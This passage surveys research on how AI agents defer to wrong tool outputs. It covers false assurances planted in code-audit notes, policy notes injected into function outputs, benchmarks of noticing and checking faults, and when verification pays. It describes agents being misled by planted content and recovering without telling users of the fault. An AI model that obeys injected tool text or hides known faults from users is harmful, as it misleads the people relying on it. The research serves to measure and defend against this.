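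Four of the seven models found significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances. The number found fell by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. Kimi K2.6 was the exception to this asymmetry, because neither kind of false note affected it. It flagged 79% of functions when given true notes.

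The researchers registered the study internally, recording digital fingerprints of the plan and the analysis script before running the models. They published the fingerprints only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot confirm the order of events. The interval comes from resampling functions, so it describes how the average for these seven models might vary with other functions and is weaker evidence about other models. Six of the seven models had a positive asymmetry (p = 0.06), and five of the seven came from two vendors.

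Shahriar and colleagues, whose work Liu and Gao discuss, concluded that cues, such as a note that an earlier analysis marked the code "SAFE", mainly change how willing a model is to flag code. Such a change should move verdicts by similar amounts in both directions. The replication suggests that specific claims, which a model can check against the code, work differently.

### How often models disputed the notes

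Nine of the 11 configurations disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances, and Kimi K3 disputed 61% and 24%. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing 36% of false alarms and 45% of false assurances. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

These rates come from a rule that matched phrases such as "false positive" and missed roughly a quarter of the disputes. Two language models also labelled a sample of answers, mostly from DeepSeek models. Their estimates were 70% to 81% for false alarms and 43% to 50% for false assurances, depending on the labeller.

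When told that a check was missing, models typically went to the operation and quoted the check in their answers. When told that a check was present, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao suggest that models look for something when told it is missing, but stop looking when told it is there.

False assurances might simply be harder to refute, because the model must show that a check is missing instead of finding one. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately against the code.

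| Claim | Share refuted when false | Share refuted when true |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 76% | 2% |
| Alarm | 79% | 45% |

Deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked, but it seldom did so during the audits. Difficulty still played some part, since among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 36 of the vulnerable functions, compared with 48 of the patched ones.

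The model often disputed false alarms, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones (right-hand column), so some of its apparent care with alarms is general scepticism. It rejected false assurances 74 points more often than true ones, but for alarms the difference was only 34 points. A model that readily dismisses false alarms may therefore dismiss real ones too, which matters for teams that use models to filter a tool's warnings.

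### A failed prompt fix and a separate check

Since the models already questioned alarms, Liu and Gao looked for a way to make them question assurances. The best prompt change on the main set of 83 functions was to reword each assurance as something the tool had reported and the model still had to verify. This raised Deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 64% to 82% (p = 0.001 after correction for testing four strategies). On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Liu and Gao had picked the rewording for its results on the original functions, and picking the best performer this way tends to exaggerate its gain.

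Two other changes didn't help with false assurances. One printed the source line each note cited, so the model had evidence that line 12 was not a check. The other removed all assurances, which also lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

After the failed replication, the researchers developed new strategies on one set and tested the best one once on another. In that strategy, a separate call to the model labels each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing call then receives the remaining notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) and left its accuracy with true notes unchanged. Qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances, which may be due to chance (p = 0.13). With true notes, its detection rate for vulnerable functions fell by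 about 5 percentage points, but the drop was not significant.

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is larger than the harm it was meant to repair. On the same test set, false assurances had lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points compared with true notes, and that fall was not significant. The gain was probably larger because a refuted assurance warns the auditor that a check is missing. The planted assurances all concerned operations that the fix had touched, so the list pointed towards the flaw. On the development set, listing the refuted claims gained 13 points, while silently deleting them gained about 6. The list would probably help less if a real analyser's wrong guarantees often concerned harmless operations.

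Real analysers also phrase their output differently and make different mistakes, some of them harder to refute than the ones used here. The models saw one short function at a time and could not look at the code that called it, as an agent in a real project often can. The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to believe the notes. This description applied to both alarms and assurances, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may have raised deference to both.

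### Wrong suggestions from users and from functions

Deference may also depend on who makes a claim. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong suggestions from a user with wrong suggestions in a function's output. It used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which an agent handles a series of user requests by calling functions that read or change a simulated system. The leaderboard scores the system's final state, so agents can reach it by different routes.

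In the user condition, the user claimed in one turn, either confidently or tentatively, that an unsuitable operation would achieve the goal. In the function condition, the researchers added an official-sounding policy note to a function's output. The note, which might be a rule to clear a temporary buffer, conflicted with what the user wanted. An agent counted as complying if it called the suggested function at least once in that turn. Across 11 models, compliance averaged 36.3% with confident users, 27.7% with tentative users and 27.8% with policy notes.

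These averages suggest that agents obey a confident user more often than a function, but the averages cover different types of turn. The user figures combine three types, while the policy notes appeared only in turns with many functions that change the system. On turns of that type, the results for four of the models were mixed. Each cell gives the compliance rate, then the change in task success in percentage points.

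| Model | Confident user | Policy note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25.9% / −8.1 | 40.1% / −23.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.8% / −6.1 | 27.9% / −14.7 |
| BitAgent Bounty 8B | 21.8% / −19.8 | 18.3% / −17.3 |
| xLAM 2 8B | 25.4% / −11.7 | 21.8% / −10.2 |

The two Qwen models followed the policy notes more often than the user, and their success rates fell more with the notes. The other two models followed the user slightly more often. A general claim that agents defer more to people, or more to tools, would be wrong for half of this small group.

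Three features of the design make the comparison less exact. First, the content changed along with the source, since the user only claimed that an operation would work, whereas the policy note gave an instruction. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is better controlled here because it used the same kinds of wrong content from a tool, a user and a context heading. Second, a policy note appeared only if the agent had successfully called the function it was attached to, yet the rate appears to count all runs, so compliance among agents that saw the note may have been higher. Third, the rate includes calls that an agent would have made without any suggestion, which raises it.

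Agents sometimes complied with the policy note and still completed the task. In tasks that an agent completed both with and without the note, it called the suggested function 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 57.1% in tasks that it completed only without the note. Some of the calls in successful runs may have been harmless, but the final score would not reveal any harmful ones.

### Preferences between human experts and algorithms

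People often distrust algorithms even when they outperform human experts. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tests whether models share this aversion by comparing the trust that models express in ratings with the choices they make in bets.

In mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on a scale of 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. They received no information about how well either performed. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The gap widened when the algorithm was labelled an "LLM agent" in the prompt and narrowed when it was labelled an expert algorithm.

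For the bets, the same models saw ten past predictions from each source and the actual outcomes, then were asked to bet $100 on one source's next prediction. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human and the algorithm each had the better record in half the trials, so a model that followed the record would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. They chose it 69.9% of the time when predicting student performance. For heart disease, they chose it 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, with the remaining answers neutral. When both sources were algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

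In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The coefficients of their regressions imply the following chances of betting on the source with the better record in a typical task:

| Models | Human has the better record | Algorithm has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
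| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet against a human who had been right nine times out of ten. The newer models nearly always followed the record, and their remaining preference for algorithms in the bets was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). Their ratings also changed, and the average gap between algorithm and human was close to zero, but every model rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict.

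Stated and revealed preferences still diverged in 2026, but in the opposite direction. The 2024 models expressed more trust in humans but bet on algorithms, whereas the newer models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. Part of this divergence is reasonable because the two tests measured different things. A model can rate cardiologists highly in general and still bet on an algorithm that has a better record. This doesn't justify the bets of the 2024 models that backed an algorithm with the worse record.

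The bets are more relevant to tool use because they show how a model weighs a source's label against evidence of its accuracy. But the model chose a source before seeing the source's next prediction, whereas an agent that has called a tool must decide whether to accept a particular output, often without a record of the tool's accuracy.

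## Noticing a fault, checking it and dropping the wrong answer

An agent that reads a wrong tool output has several chances to go wrong before it answers. *Tools Fail* divided the agent's job into detecting the failure, inferring its source and planning a recovery, but studied only detection. Several experiments published in 2026 also recorded what happened afterwards. Their measures differ, but most of them fit into five stages:

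- Exposure: the wrong output reaches the agent.
- Noticing: the agent treats the output as a problem.
- Fresh check: the agent gathers new evidence about it.
- Evidence: the check returns the right value, the same wrong value, or nothing useful.
- Final answer: the agent keeps the wrong value or drops it.

An agent can skip stages. It may check every output as a matter of routine, for example, without suspecting any of them.

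### What a wrong answer or an extra call leaves open

The table shows six ways the revenue task could go. The tool's answer is Store A, but the sales data show that Store B had the highest revenue.

| Reads the wrong output | Notices a problem | Makes a check | The check returns | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | – | Store A |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | Store A |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Store A | Store A |
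| Yes | Yes | Yes | Store B | Store A |
| Yes | No | Yes | Store B | Store B |
| No | No | No | – | Store B |

Four of these runs end on Store A, and each needs a different remedy. An agent that noticed nothing might benefit from a warning. One that noticed a problem but carried on needs a reason or a way to check. An agent whose check repeated the error needs another source, while one whose check returned Store B had the right answer and didn't use it.

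An extra tool call is just as ambiguous, because two of the three runs with a check end with the wrong store. Even a right answer may not show that the agent caught the error. In the last row, the agent never saw the error, perhaps because it called a different tool.

Average error rates also don't show which stage failed. Suppose two agents each read 100 wrong outputs and end up with 60 wrong answers. The first checks only 40 of the outputs, and always finds and uses the right value. The second checks all 100, but 60 of its checks return the same error. Checking more outputs could help the first agent but not the second, which already checks them all.

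### Paired runs over unchanged tables

Tao and Yin built ToxicBench, the benchmark behind the revenue example, to record these stages in data analysis. Each task runs twice with the same agent, model, question and data, once with the tools' true outputs and once with a program that inserts an error into them. The program does not change the source table, so the agent can still find the right answer there.

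The main evaluation has 118 tasks on small invented tables, most with fewer than a dozen rows. In the 58 numerical tasks, the planted errors include scaled totals, swapped denominators and amounts attached to the wrong store. The other 60 tasks concern labels, column meanings and retrieved evidence.

| Measure | What counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | A right final answer | All runs |
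| Delivery | At least one output that the program actually changed | All runs with corruption switched on |
| Anomaly detection | A final response that names a conflict, an implausible value or a possible tool error | Exposed runs |
| Validation | A new tool call after the corrupted output that produces relevant evidence | Exposed runs |
| Recovery | A right final answer after detection or validation | Exposed runs |
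| Adoption | A final answer that matches the corrupted one | Exposed runs |
| Blind compliance | Adoption with neither detection nor validation | Exposed runs |
| Adoption after a check | Adoption despite validation | Exposed runs |

The denominators matter most for adoption after a check, because a low rate can mean either that agents use their checks well or that they seldom check.

Two people labelled a sample that contained 77 exposed runs. They found a fresh check in 64 runs, recovery in 60 and adoption in 14. Ten of the adoptions were blind, out of 13 runs without a check, and the other four followed a check. The rate of adoption after a check is 4 out of 77, or 5%, by ToxicBench's definition, and 4 out of 64, or 6%, among the runs with a check. Many of the runs used protocols that forced a second attempt, so the counts are better for showing how the measures relate to each other than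 for showing how ordinary agents behave.

For ordinary agents, Tao and Yin ran a GPT model in three common agent frameworks:

| Framework | Success, true outputs | Success, corrupted outputs | Exposed runs | Blind compliance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 101 | 37.6% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 87 | 52.9% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 101 | 26.7% | 32% |

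Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. These figures understate the harm to exposed runs because they include runs in which the agent never received a corrupted output. If the unexposed runs succeeded as often as the clean ones, success among exposed runs fell by about 37, 53 and 30 points. These falls are close to the blind-compliance rates, which suggests that most of the additional failures came from agents that neither noticed the error nor checked. The comparison is approximate because the automatic scorer found eight of the ten cases of blind compliance that the human labellers found.

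Other models also lost accuracy. On 34 of the numerical tasks, averaged over the same frameworks, the success rate fell from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 86% to 53% for Qwen3.6-35B.

### Errors that leave the right value in view

An agent may resist a planted error because it judged the output well or because the output still contained the right value. A plain Claude Haiku 4.5 agent received a corrupted output in 40 of ToxicBench's numerical tasks and answered at least 29 of them correctly. But the scorer detected a fresh check in only about 3% of those runs and no recovery in any of them.

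Tao and Yin's later experiment suggests one explanation. It used 24 tasks on public data about penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and each tool output gave its result in three forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 20 of the 24 tasks correctly when the program changed only one form, but none when it changed all three. An error that leaves the correct result elsewhere in the output can therefore make an agent look much more resistant than it is.

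A fault can also remove so much evidence that recovery becomes impossible. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested models on 144 cases where a tool's output had lost evidence. Of the cases with light damage, 47.9% were solved by at least one model, compared with 52.1% of those with medium damage and 2.1% of those with heavy damage. These rates don't establish how many cases still had enough evidence to solve, because a model may have guessed correctly, and a person who judged 60 of the cases could recover evidence that the models did not.

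### How often agents notice

Kraishan measured noticing separately from recovery in 1,920 trials on tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with at most one planted fault per trial. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reporting rates for the three kinds of explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were within a percentage point of each other, although each kind requires a different response.

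The 26.8% matters because an agent that complained about 58.8% of correct and faulty outputs alike would seem to catch more than half of the silent faults without telling them apart from correct ones.

Simply subtracting it from the other two rates is slightly harsh, because an agent can notice the planted fault in a trial where it would have complained anyway. If agents that miss the fault complain at the usual rate, then:

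reported = noticed + (1 − noticed) × 0.268

By this estimate, agents notice about 44% of silent faults and 88% of explicit ones. Both corrections assume that a planted fault doesn't change how often agents complain about other things.

These rates also count a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it. A language model labelled each case from the tool's result and the agent's next words, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of 92 trials.

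*RITE*, the study of shopping agents, used a stricter definition and found that models noticed faults less often. It counted a run as noticing only if the model identified an anomaly and took a related step to remedy it. Ten models each continued from the recorded first part of an e-commerce task, so that they all met the same output after the same history. Each recording had three versions, which at a chosen point contained the right value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. The benchmark has 167 of these sets of three. Models met the standard for noticing in 20.8% to 33.6% of runs with a plausible wrong value, compared with 46.8% to 59.4% of runs with an explicit failure.

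*RITE* summarises the damage with a retention ratio:

retention = success rate with the silent error / success rate with the right value

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest retention, at 0.526, with its success rate falling from 76.5% to 40.3%. GLM-5.2 had the lowest, at 0.345. Excluding cases where the wrong value would not have changed the recommendation or other result lowered mean retention only slightly, from 0.416 to 0.408.

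The rate at which models notice a kind of error doesn't, on its own, show how well they handle it. Models noticed 34.2% of errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, more than any other kind, but retention was only 0.297. They noticed 25.8% of errors that substituted a similar product or other entity, and retention was 0.608. Numerical errors may do more damage later in the task.

Extra reasoning did not help models notice faults either. Kraishan compared each of three reasoning models with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to generalize from, and the clearest difference came from the Qwen pair.

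### From noticing to checking

In *RITE*, calling the tool again would normally return the right value. Yet in 57.8% of the runs where a model noticed the silent error, the planted value was still the latest one it had from that tool. Among runs where the model noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded if it called the tool again and 38.7% if it did not. Some of that difference may arise because models repeat the call in easier cases.

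In Kraishan's pooled data, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed a fault and 55.7% of those where they did not. But they noticed missing tools far more often than wrong values, and missing tools were much harder to recover from. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with somewhat better recovery. This association weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also allowed for differences between models.

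Telling models to check tool outputs has had mixed results. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

*When Tools Lie* required a check in one arrangement. After the agent submitted a solution to a mathematics problem, the program returned it once and asked the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and answer. Two other arrangements offered a check that the agent could ignore. One let it consult a fresh copy of the model that hadn't seen its work, and the other let it test the result by a different mathematical method. In the table below, the accuracies cover trials with a corrupted tool result, and the other columns combine both models.

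| Arrangement | Haiku accuracy | Sonnet accuracy | Trials with any check | Right after a check | Right without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 81.5% | – | – | – |
| Required reflection | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

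With optional checking, accuracy stayed near 80%, little better than with none. Agents answered correctly in almost every trial where they checked, so the difference seems to lie mainly in how often they did. In the fresh-reviewer condition, for example:

accuracy = 0.685 × 1.00 + 0.315 × 0.353 ≈ 0.80

If these agents had checked in 90.9% of trials and the success rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 94%. That estimate is probably too high, because agents may check when an error is easy to spot. Repeating a calculation also counted as a check here. The agents consulted the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials.

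The perfect score comes from 31 problems, many of them easy enough for the models to solve unaided. The corruption also affected at most one call, so an agent that repeated the call received the true result. Agents did this in 11 of the 55 required-reflection trials, so some of the recovery came from retrying. Required reflection did little harm when the tools were right. Each model wrongly challenged a correct output in one of 31 trials and still got every graded answer right.

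*RITE* tested a similar requirement on longer tasks by making models consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. With this requirement, all three models noticed more errors and called the tool again more often. GLM-5.2 repeated the call more than three times as often as without it. Final success improved modestly at most, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not succeed more often.

Agents may also stop because they don't know where else to look. *Outcome Monitors* added a program that learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that prices are positive or that a returned flight number matches the one requested. When an output breaks a rule, the program leaves the output in place and adds a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use to recover. On 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, four models completed 10.9% without the notes and 28.1% with them.

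Further tests separated the effect of the warning from that of the list of tools. Two models each attempted 57 tasks, for 114 runs per condition. They completed 29 runs with no note, 30 with a bare warning and 43 with a warning plus the list. Adding the list raised the completion rate by about 11 percentage points over the warning alone (p = 0.028).

In this comparison, however, the warning appeared on every tool output, right or wrong, so it couldn't help an agent pick out the faulty one. Another test attached the warning and the list either to the suspicious output or to the next normal one. The models completed 33 tasks with the first placement and 32 with the second. This is no clear difference, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

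The list gave agents new information, because no tool's description named its substitutes. In the main test, agents that received a note switched to a listed substitute 48.6% of the time. The benefit appeared mainly when a fault would otherwise have blocked the task, and notes could also mislead agents. In 114 fault-free runs, agents that received false warnings completed five tasks they had failed without the monitor and failed five they had completed without it.

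### What a second attempt finds

If a fault occurs only once, an agent can recover by starting again, even if it never suspected an error. Tao and Yin therefore compared instructions to verify with a plain second attempt. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 118 ToxicBench tasks under four protocols. In the protocols with two attempts, they kept the second answer.

| Protocol | Success with corrupted outputs |
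|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, with no instruction to verify | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the answer from the first | 90% |
| The same, plus a checklist for both attempts | 97% |

Scores rose eight points with the verification checklist, but they rose 11 with a plain second attempt, which served as the control. This difference doesn't show that the checklist does harm. On 20 tasks that people also scored, the automatic scorer gave the checklist 80%, while the human labellers gave both it and the plain second attempt 100%. The safest reading is that the checklist had no clear advantage over another try.

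The second attempt works because the program corrupted only the first suitable output, so later calls, including those in the second attempt, returned true values. To test this explanation, Tao and Yin used the 24 public-data tasks and took the runs in which all forms of the number were wrong. The model then either reviewed its earlier work or started over, and received a new copy of the tool's output that was either right or wrong. Each task ran twice under each condition.

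| Second stage | New output right | New output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Review the earlier work | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

In this test, the outcome depended almost entirely on the new output. When that output was wrong, the model could still have used other evidence. For example, it could have checked a corrupted mean by querying the sum and the count, which the program did not corrupt. It made no successful query of this kind in any of the 96 runs with a wrong new output. The experiment shows that agents follow the evidence a check returns, but it does not show how much of the earlier 11-point gain came from clean evidence.

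A smaller comparison did not reproduce the gain. It used 16 tasks and a corrected version of the corruption program, and a single attempt per task already solved all of them, so a second attempt could not improve the result.

A check may not expose an error if its own output is corrupted too. In 1,572 runs with two attempts, the program corrupted each suitable output with a probability between 25% and 100%. The scorer found 101 runs in which the agent adopted the error after a check. In 78 of them, every check that counted returned corrupted evidence. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered output, but the automatic analysis could find the right answer in only one of these runs. It would therefore be unfair to say that most of these agents ignored a correction.

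Blind compliance is a misleading score in this setting. When the program corrupted every suitable output, the blind compliance rate was zero for all three protocols and all three types of task. Yet agents adopted the planted answer after a check in 3% to 38% of exposed runs, though the 38% figure came from a set of only 13 tasks. A second attempt almost always produces a fresh tool call, so the run can't count as blind compliance even when that call returns the same error.

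### Losing the right answer after finding it

*RITE* also followed agents that called the original tool again. In 87 of 147 such runs, the agent got the right value. In the other 60, it got a value that matched neither the right one nor the planted one. In some of those 60 runs, the agent still had usable evidence but failed to use it. In one, the agent reconstructed the correct timestamps for a broadcast and used them in its next call, but redefined the opening period and picked the wrong comment. In others, the agent merged two results when the task required choosing between them, or added claims that the evidence didn't support.

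In these failures, the agent had already dropped the tool's wrong answer, so they are not cases of inherited deference. A scorer based only on the final answer counts them together with cases of copying.

A measure can also miss errors in what the agent tells the user. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if the simulated environment ended in the same state as in one of its fault-free runs. By this measure, agents recovered in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But a wrong value may never change the environment if the agent only reads it. An agent could book the right flight, tell the user the wrong price and still count as having recovered.

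### Recoveries that the user never hears about

Agents that recover from a wrong tool output seem to do so mostly without acknowledging the error. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The experiment covered 3,175 runs, three models and six kinds of change. Of the runs that received a judgement, 87.5% still ended on the right answer. Those that did so without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong made up 54.8% of judged runs, or about 63% of the correct ones.

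The high recovery rate calls for some caution, because every run started from a question the agent had already answered correctly and every later tool call returned unaltered output. Recovery varied by model and condition, from 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and from 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that read well.

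Agents left anomalies unreported even more often in ToxicBench. In the labelled sample, agents mentioned an anomaly in the final response of only one of the 77 exposed runs, so at least 59 of the 60 recoveries went unmentioned.

An agent can recover silently in different ways. It may spot the error and correct it without comment, as some did in *When Tools Lie*. It may happen to repeat the call after the fault has passed, or it may answer from memory without using the tool's output. Only the first involves judging the output, so a silent right answer is good evidence that the error did not harm that answer, but weak evidence of selective verification.

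Measures based on who was right still count a silent recovery as appropriate reliance, because the tool was wrong and the agent ended on the right answer. Relative self-reliance requires only that on items the model could already answer. A user who asked for a single fact may want only the right answer. Reporting every suspected fault could also do harm. Kraishan's agents complained about more than a quarter of the successful calls, and Parasuraman and Riley warned that frequent false alarms lead people to neglect an aid.

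If an agent doesn't tell the user about a persistent fault, the fault stays in place for the next agent or person who uses the tool. The user also can't review the agent's decision, which may have been to reject a correct output. A timeout or brief glitch that disappears on a second call may not be worth reporting, but a sales tool that still attaches revenue to the wrong store is, even if the agent found the right store in the raw rows.

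The answer and the disclosure therefore need separate scores. An agent that finds Store B without reporting the tool's fault has relied on the tool appropriately for that question, but the unreported fault could mislead whoever uses the tool next. If the conflict remains unresolved, silence is harder to defend even when the answer is right, because the user cannot know that the agent chose between two conflicting sources.

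## When checking a tool's output is worth the cost

Whether an agent should check a tool's output depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how reliable the check is and how much harm an error would do. Neither always accepting nor always checking is a sensible standard, because an agent that always accepts adopts all of the tool's errors, while one that always checks spends resources on every output and rejects some correct ones when the check is wrong.

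### A rule for a single check

Suppose an agent will accept an output unless a check rejects it. It should make the check if:

(chance the output is wrong) × (chance the check catches the error) × (loss avoided) > fee + (chance the output is right) × (chance the check rejects it anyway) × (loss from rejecting it)

Checking a tool's output takes time and extra computation as well as money. Catching an error avoids the full loss from a wrong answer only if the agent has a right answer to use instead, and it may not.

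Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and a check catches 80% of its wrong outputs but also rejects 5% of its correct ones. Accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one causes a loss of 10.

benefit = 0.10 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.80

harm = 0.90 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

The check is worth up to 0.35, so the agent should make it if the fee is lower. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the benefit falls to 0.16 and the harm rises to 0.49, so the agent should skip the check even if it is free.

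The same check's rejections are less reliable when errors are rarer. With a 10% fault rate, 64% of the outputs it rejects are wrong. With a 2% fault rate, only about 25% are, so an agent that knew this would accept an output whether or not the check rejected it.

Decision theorists measure this with the expected value of information, which is how much seeing a result lowers the expected loss from later decisions, before subtracting the fee. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, even if the result makes the agent much more certain. It is never negative for an agent that uses results well. The net harm in the 2% case arises when an agent obeys every rejection.

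The rule assumes that the agent accepts outputs by default, which stops making sense when a tool is wrong more than half the time. With these losses, even a check that uses no resources improves decisions only if the fault rate is between about 6% and 83%. Above that range, the agent should reject the output without checking.

Real checks can have far more false alarms than the one in the example. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers on a mixture of valid and faulty citations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the faulty ones and flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting every citation it flagged would help only if more than about 14.5% of citations were faulty. Database lookups raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also its false-alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. When a person reviews each flag,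 a false alarm only takes up the reviewer's time, so checking is worthwhile at lower fault rates.

The loss from acting on a wrong output depends on what the agent is about to do. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has stored a shipping address. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases. They also show that when the check is imperfect and an error would be serious enough, the agent should skip the check and decline to act, because even a passed check would leave too much risk.

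A check is also worth less if it shares the tool's fault. If a shared source cut detection from 80% to 40% in the first example, the benefit would fall to 0.40 while the harm stayed at 0.45. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyses a test that uses few resources but becomes less reliable when the tool does. In one version of the paper's model, the agent should use this test only while it believes the tool is probably healthy. Otherwise it should spend more resources on an independent check or make no check. The model is simplified and was tested only in simulations.

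### Checking everything, nothing or a selection

Suppose half of a tool's outputs have a 2% chance of being wrong, the other half have an 18% chance, and the agent can tell which half an output belongs to. With the same check and a fee of 0.10, the average cost per output is 1.00 if the agent accepts everything, 0.75 if it checks everything, and about 0.54 if it checks only the riskier half.

Experiments with coding agents show a similar pattern, though the checks were on the agent's proposed actions, not its tools' outputs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that chose among alternative actions on 500 software tasks. Without checking, the agent solved 75.5% of tasks. When the small model compared alternatives at every step, the agent solved 76.4% at 2.26 times the original cost. When the same model did this only for actions it had scored poorly, about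 13% of steps, the agent solved 76.9% at 1.20 times the cost. After training, the small model intervened on only 3.4% of steps, and the agent solved 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. The differences in success are close to the variation the researchers report, so the clearer result is that selective checking cost less than checking every step. The cost figures also exclude the cost of running the small model.

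Wang and colleagues compared policies for agents acting on stored information that might be out of date. Task success was 68.2% with no checks, 74.6% when the agent checked everything and 73.9% when it checked selectively. Selective checking had a 38% lower checking cost than checking everything. It was also more cautious, letting 44% of actions go ahead compared with 63%.

*RSure-Agent* (2026) is closer to ordinary tool use. It describes an agent that analyses satellite and aerial images and checks each tool output before using it. The checks raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points but required 17.56% more model calls. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be, which accuracy doesn't measure.

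### A benchmark where the best decision is known

To judge whether an agent was right to check, researchers need to know what would have happened on average if it had not. They can calculate this for the 324 scenarios in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), because each prompt states every probability and cost. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, such as weighing conflicting advice or dividing up work. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or pay for a safer alternative.

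A decision can affect later ones, because it may reveal how good the partner is or change how well the partner performs. The researchers therefore work backwards from the end. The expected cost of an action is what it costs now plus the average cost of the decisions that follow, assuming the model makes those as well as possible:

Q(h, a) = expected cost now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = the lowest Q(h, a) among the available actions

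Here h is everything the model has received so far, a is an action and o is the feedback that might follow. The sum runs over all possible feedback, and V is zero after the third decision. Regret is the extra expected cost of the chosen action, Q(h, a) − V(h). Like strategy grading, regret depends on the information available to the model at the time, not on the outcome.

In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs, using either a partner who may fail or a backup that always succeeds for a fee. The first and third jobs are of the same kind. The expected total cost is 6.63 if the model delegates the first job and 7.54 if it uses the backup, so the regret from using the backup is 0.91. Of this, 0.68 is the higher price of the backup on the first job. The other 0.23 is the value of seeing how the partner does, because delegating the third job is cheaper than the backup after a success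 but not after a failure.

Seven models ran each scenario once. The table gives regret as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. The last two columns cover 74 scenarios in which the model could first pay to test one of two partners, and one of the partners might later be replaced. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these scenarios and worthwhile in the other 42.

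| Model | Decisions right | All three right | Mean regret | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 2 |
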